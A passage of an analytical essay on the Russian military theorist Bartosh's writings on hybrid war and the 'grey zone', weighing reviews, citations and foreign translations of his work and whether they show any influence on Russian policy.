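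Kudryavtsev spends most of the review on his own theory. He describes a world in which a few centres of power, including Russia, China, the European Union and an American-led "Atlantic" group, draw in people, money and resources. The countries between them form the grey zone, where nuclear-armed powers settle their differences because they are unlikely to fight each other directly. He thinks these countries cannot be truly sovereign and must sooner or later come under a great power's influence, willingly or not.

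In this version the grey zone is a territory made up of countries whose wishes matter little. Bartosh's 2025 paper uses the term for a level of hostility below open war. Kudryavtsev credits Bartosh with describing the grey zone both as a territory and as a stage in the preparation of a larger war, and approves of both ideas. He also suggests measuring the zone by area, population, loyalty to the authorities and the strength of local armed groups.

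Kudryavtsev praises the book's novelty and "state patriotism", and recommends it for university teaching and for the design of government and military information systems. He does not question any of Bartosh's facts. His one real criticism is that Bartosh quotes too many American documents and specialists. He thinks one should doubt the professionalism of American military experts as a matter of principle, and that Bartosh should rely more on Russian scholars and use more examples from current events.

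Persson, a Swedish critic, and Kudryavtsev, a Russian admirer, both noticed Bartosh's dependence on American sources. Persson objected that Bartosh used them inconsistently, and Kudryavtsev that he used them so much. Bartosh's 2025 paper cites no American military or think-tank document, and four of its nine references are to his own books. He may have been responding to the criticism, but the paper is on philosophy, where he would have had less use for such documents anyway.

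The journal published Shevtsov's review of *Questions of the Theory of Hybrid War* on 23 December 2022. Shevtsov was a colonel general and an adviser to the director of the National Guard, the internal security force that Russia set up in 2016. He had been the senior Russian officer at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium during the Bosnian peacekeeping mission of the mid-1990s. If Finch is right about Bartosh's posting, the two men may have known each other then, though there is no source for this.

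Shevtsov, a general, advised the director of the National Guard, which helps explain his interest in the book. Persson notes that one of the Guard's tasks is to manage civil disobedience, and that it trains with the army for events like the 2014 protests in Kyiv. Shevtsov's five pages on the book in an academic journal show some interest in Bartosh within the security establishment, but they do not show that the National Guard used his ideas.

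### Citations and a translation

Bazavluk and Kovalev cite *Global Hybrid War* in a 2025 article on information warfare for the claim that the United States began the information confrontation to preserve its dominance. Bartosh describes a plan in which Russia would first be broken up and placed under outside control. The United States would then take control of China, followed by India and other Eurasian states.

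The two scholars say that official American strategy reflects a similar logic, because it names Russia and China as the main threats. But naming a country as a threat is very different from planning to dismember it. They cite Bartosh as an authority without testing his claim. Kovalev also works at the institute that publishes *Eurasian Integration*, so this citation and the two Russian reviews are not entirely independent evidence of Bartosh's reputation.

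Their article cites a 1996 report by RAND, one of Bartosh's American sources. The editor warns in a note that Russia now considers RAND's activities "undesirable".

The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Department of Defense, translated his 2016 article on information warfare, which is the most substantial sign of foreign interest in his work. Two of the Center's specialists discussed the article in *Russian Information Warfare Strategy* in December 2023 (Maddox and Liflyandchick 2023). They valued it because it defines information warfare and states its aims more explicitly than Gerasimov's well-known 2013 article, and because few Russian writings of this kind are accessible in the West. They call Bartosh one of Russia's "most prolific authors" on the subject, but they link to Finch's review and apparently rely on it, so their description is weak as independent evidence of his standing.

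Use of Bartosh's work by an American military body or Russian academics does not show that he has influenced Russian policy. The American body can find his work useful even if the Kremlin ignores it, and the academics can cite him because he conveniently says what they already think. An official document that adopted an idea peculiar to Bartosh, such as his idea of a department for modelling wars, would be evidence of influence.

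The dates are also a reason for caution about Bartosh's influence on state policy. According to Persson, Russia's National Security Strategy first listed colour revolutions as a threat in 2015, and in 2017 the General Staff's academy introduced a course that covers ways to counter them. Bartosh's first book on the subject came out in 2018. Some of his articles were earlier, but by 2013 another Russian analyst, Karyakin, had written a book dealing with controlled chaos and colour revolutions. In 2024 Bartosh himself was still complaining that hybrid war had barely entered the state's planning documents.

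### Whose practice do the books describe?

Persson says that Russian military theorists treat hybrid war as a Western model used against Russia. Jójárt and the American specialists Maddox and Liflyandchick see Russia's own conduct in Bartosh's work. They rely on his articles rather than his books. Jójárt used three from 2017 and 2018, and Maddox and Liflyandchick used the one from 2016.

Bartosh's books appear to support Persson. They always present the West as starting the attack, and the current hybrid wars they list, from Iraq and Libya to Ukraine and the Arctic, are all waged by the West. Most of his remedies are defensive. The main sign to the contrary is his praise for Russia's "non-linear strategy" in Syria, which Jójárt had already noted in an article. Bartosh could answer that Russia was only countering a Western hybrid war, but he would still be crediting Russia with a very similar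 method.

Jójárt also gives a theoretical reason for reading Bartosh this way. The Soviet marshal Vasily Sokolovsky held that the laws of strategy are objective and apply to both sides. If hybrid war is now the general form of war, as Bartosh believes, what he says about it must also apply to Russia.

Jójárt then compares the articles with events. Bartosh wrote that a hybrid war wears out strategies and ideas as well as soldiers, so an aggressor may have to change its goals. Jójárt argues that Moscow probably wanted a land corridor to Crimea at first and later settled for keeping the separatist regions inside Ukraine to weaken the country and block its entry into NATO. Bartosh also wrote that such a war is easier to start than to finish and needs an exit strategy, and Jójárt saw no exit for Russia in eastern Ukraine. Both comparisons fit well, but the second proves little because Bartosh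 counted Iraq and Libya as Western hybrid wars and could have learned the importance of an exit strategy from either.

Maddox and Liflyandchick apply Bartosh's two strategies, attrition and destruction, to Russia. They compare attrition with the years of propaganda before the invasions of 2014 and 2022, including the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. They say Russia had to switch to destruction, which they call "annihilation", when Ukrainians resisted in 2022. Their examples include rerouting internet traffic in occupied areas through Russian servers and suppressing the Ukrainian language. The comparison is loose, because destruction in Bartosh's scheme takes a few weeks and Russia's full-scale war was nearly two years old when they wrote.

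Maddox and Liflyandchick also treat Bartosh's definition of information warfare as a statement of what its goal should be, but he was almost certainly describing what he thought the West does. In their translation, the attacker wants to disrupt the victims' "ability to resist aggression", and a writer setting goals for his own country would hardly call its actions aggression. They partly concede this when they say that his article shows how Russia sees itself as always on the defensive in information war.

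Bazavluk and Kovalev draw offensive advice from a defensive theory. They cite Bartosh on American aggression, then suggest that Russia might do well to cultivate a "culture of fear", so that a signal from Moscow alone would make its opponents apprehensive. Persson accepts that Russia was the aggressor in Ukraine and Syria, but objects to the idea that it had a finished doctrine for a new kind of war, because its theorists were still working one out.

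Jójárt concludes that Russia's way of fighting in Ukraine looks like a copy of its own mistaken picture of Western warfare. If so, writers such as Bartosh described an imaginary Western method, Russia used something like it in 2014, and Bartosh's later articles absorbed the results. Bartosh's writings are consistent with the first and last of these steps, but they do not show whether Russia copied the imaginary method. That would require evidence about the people who planned the war.
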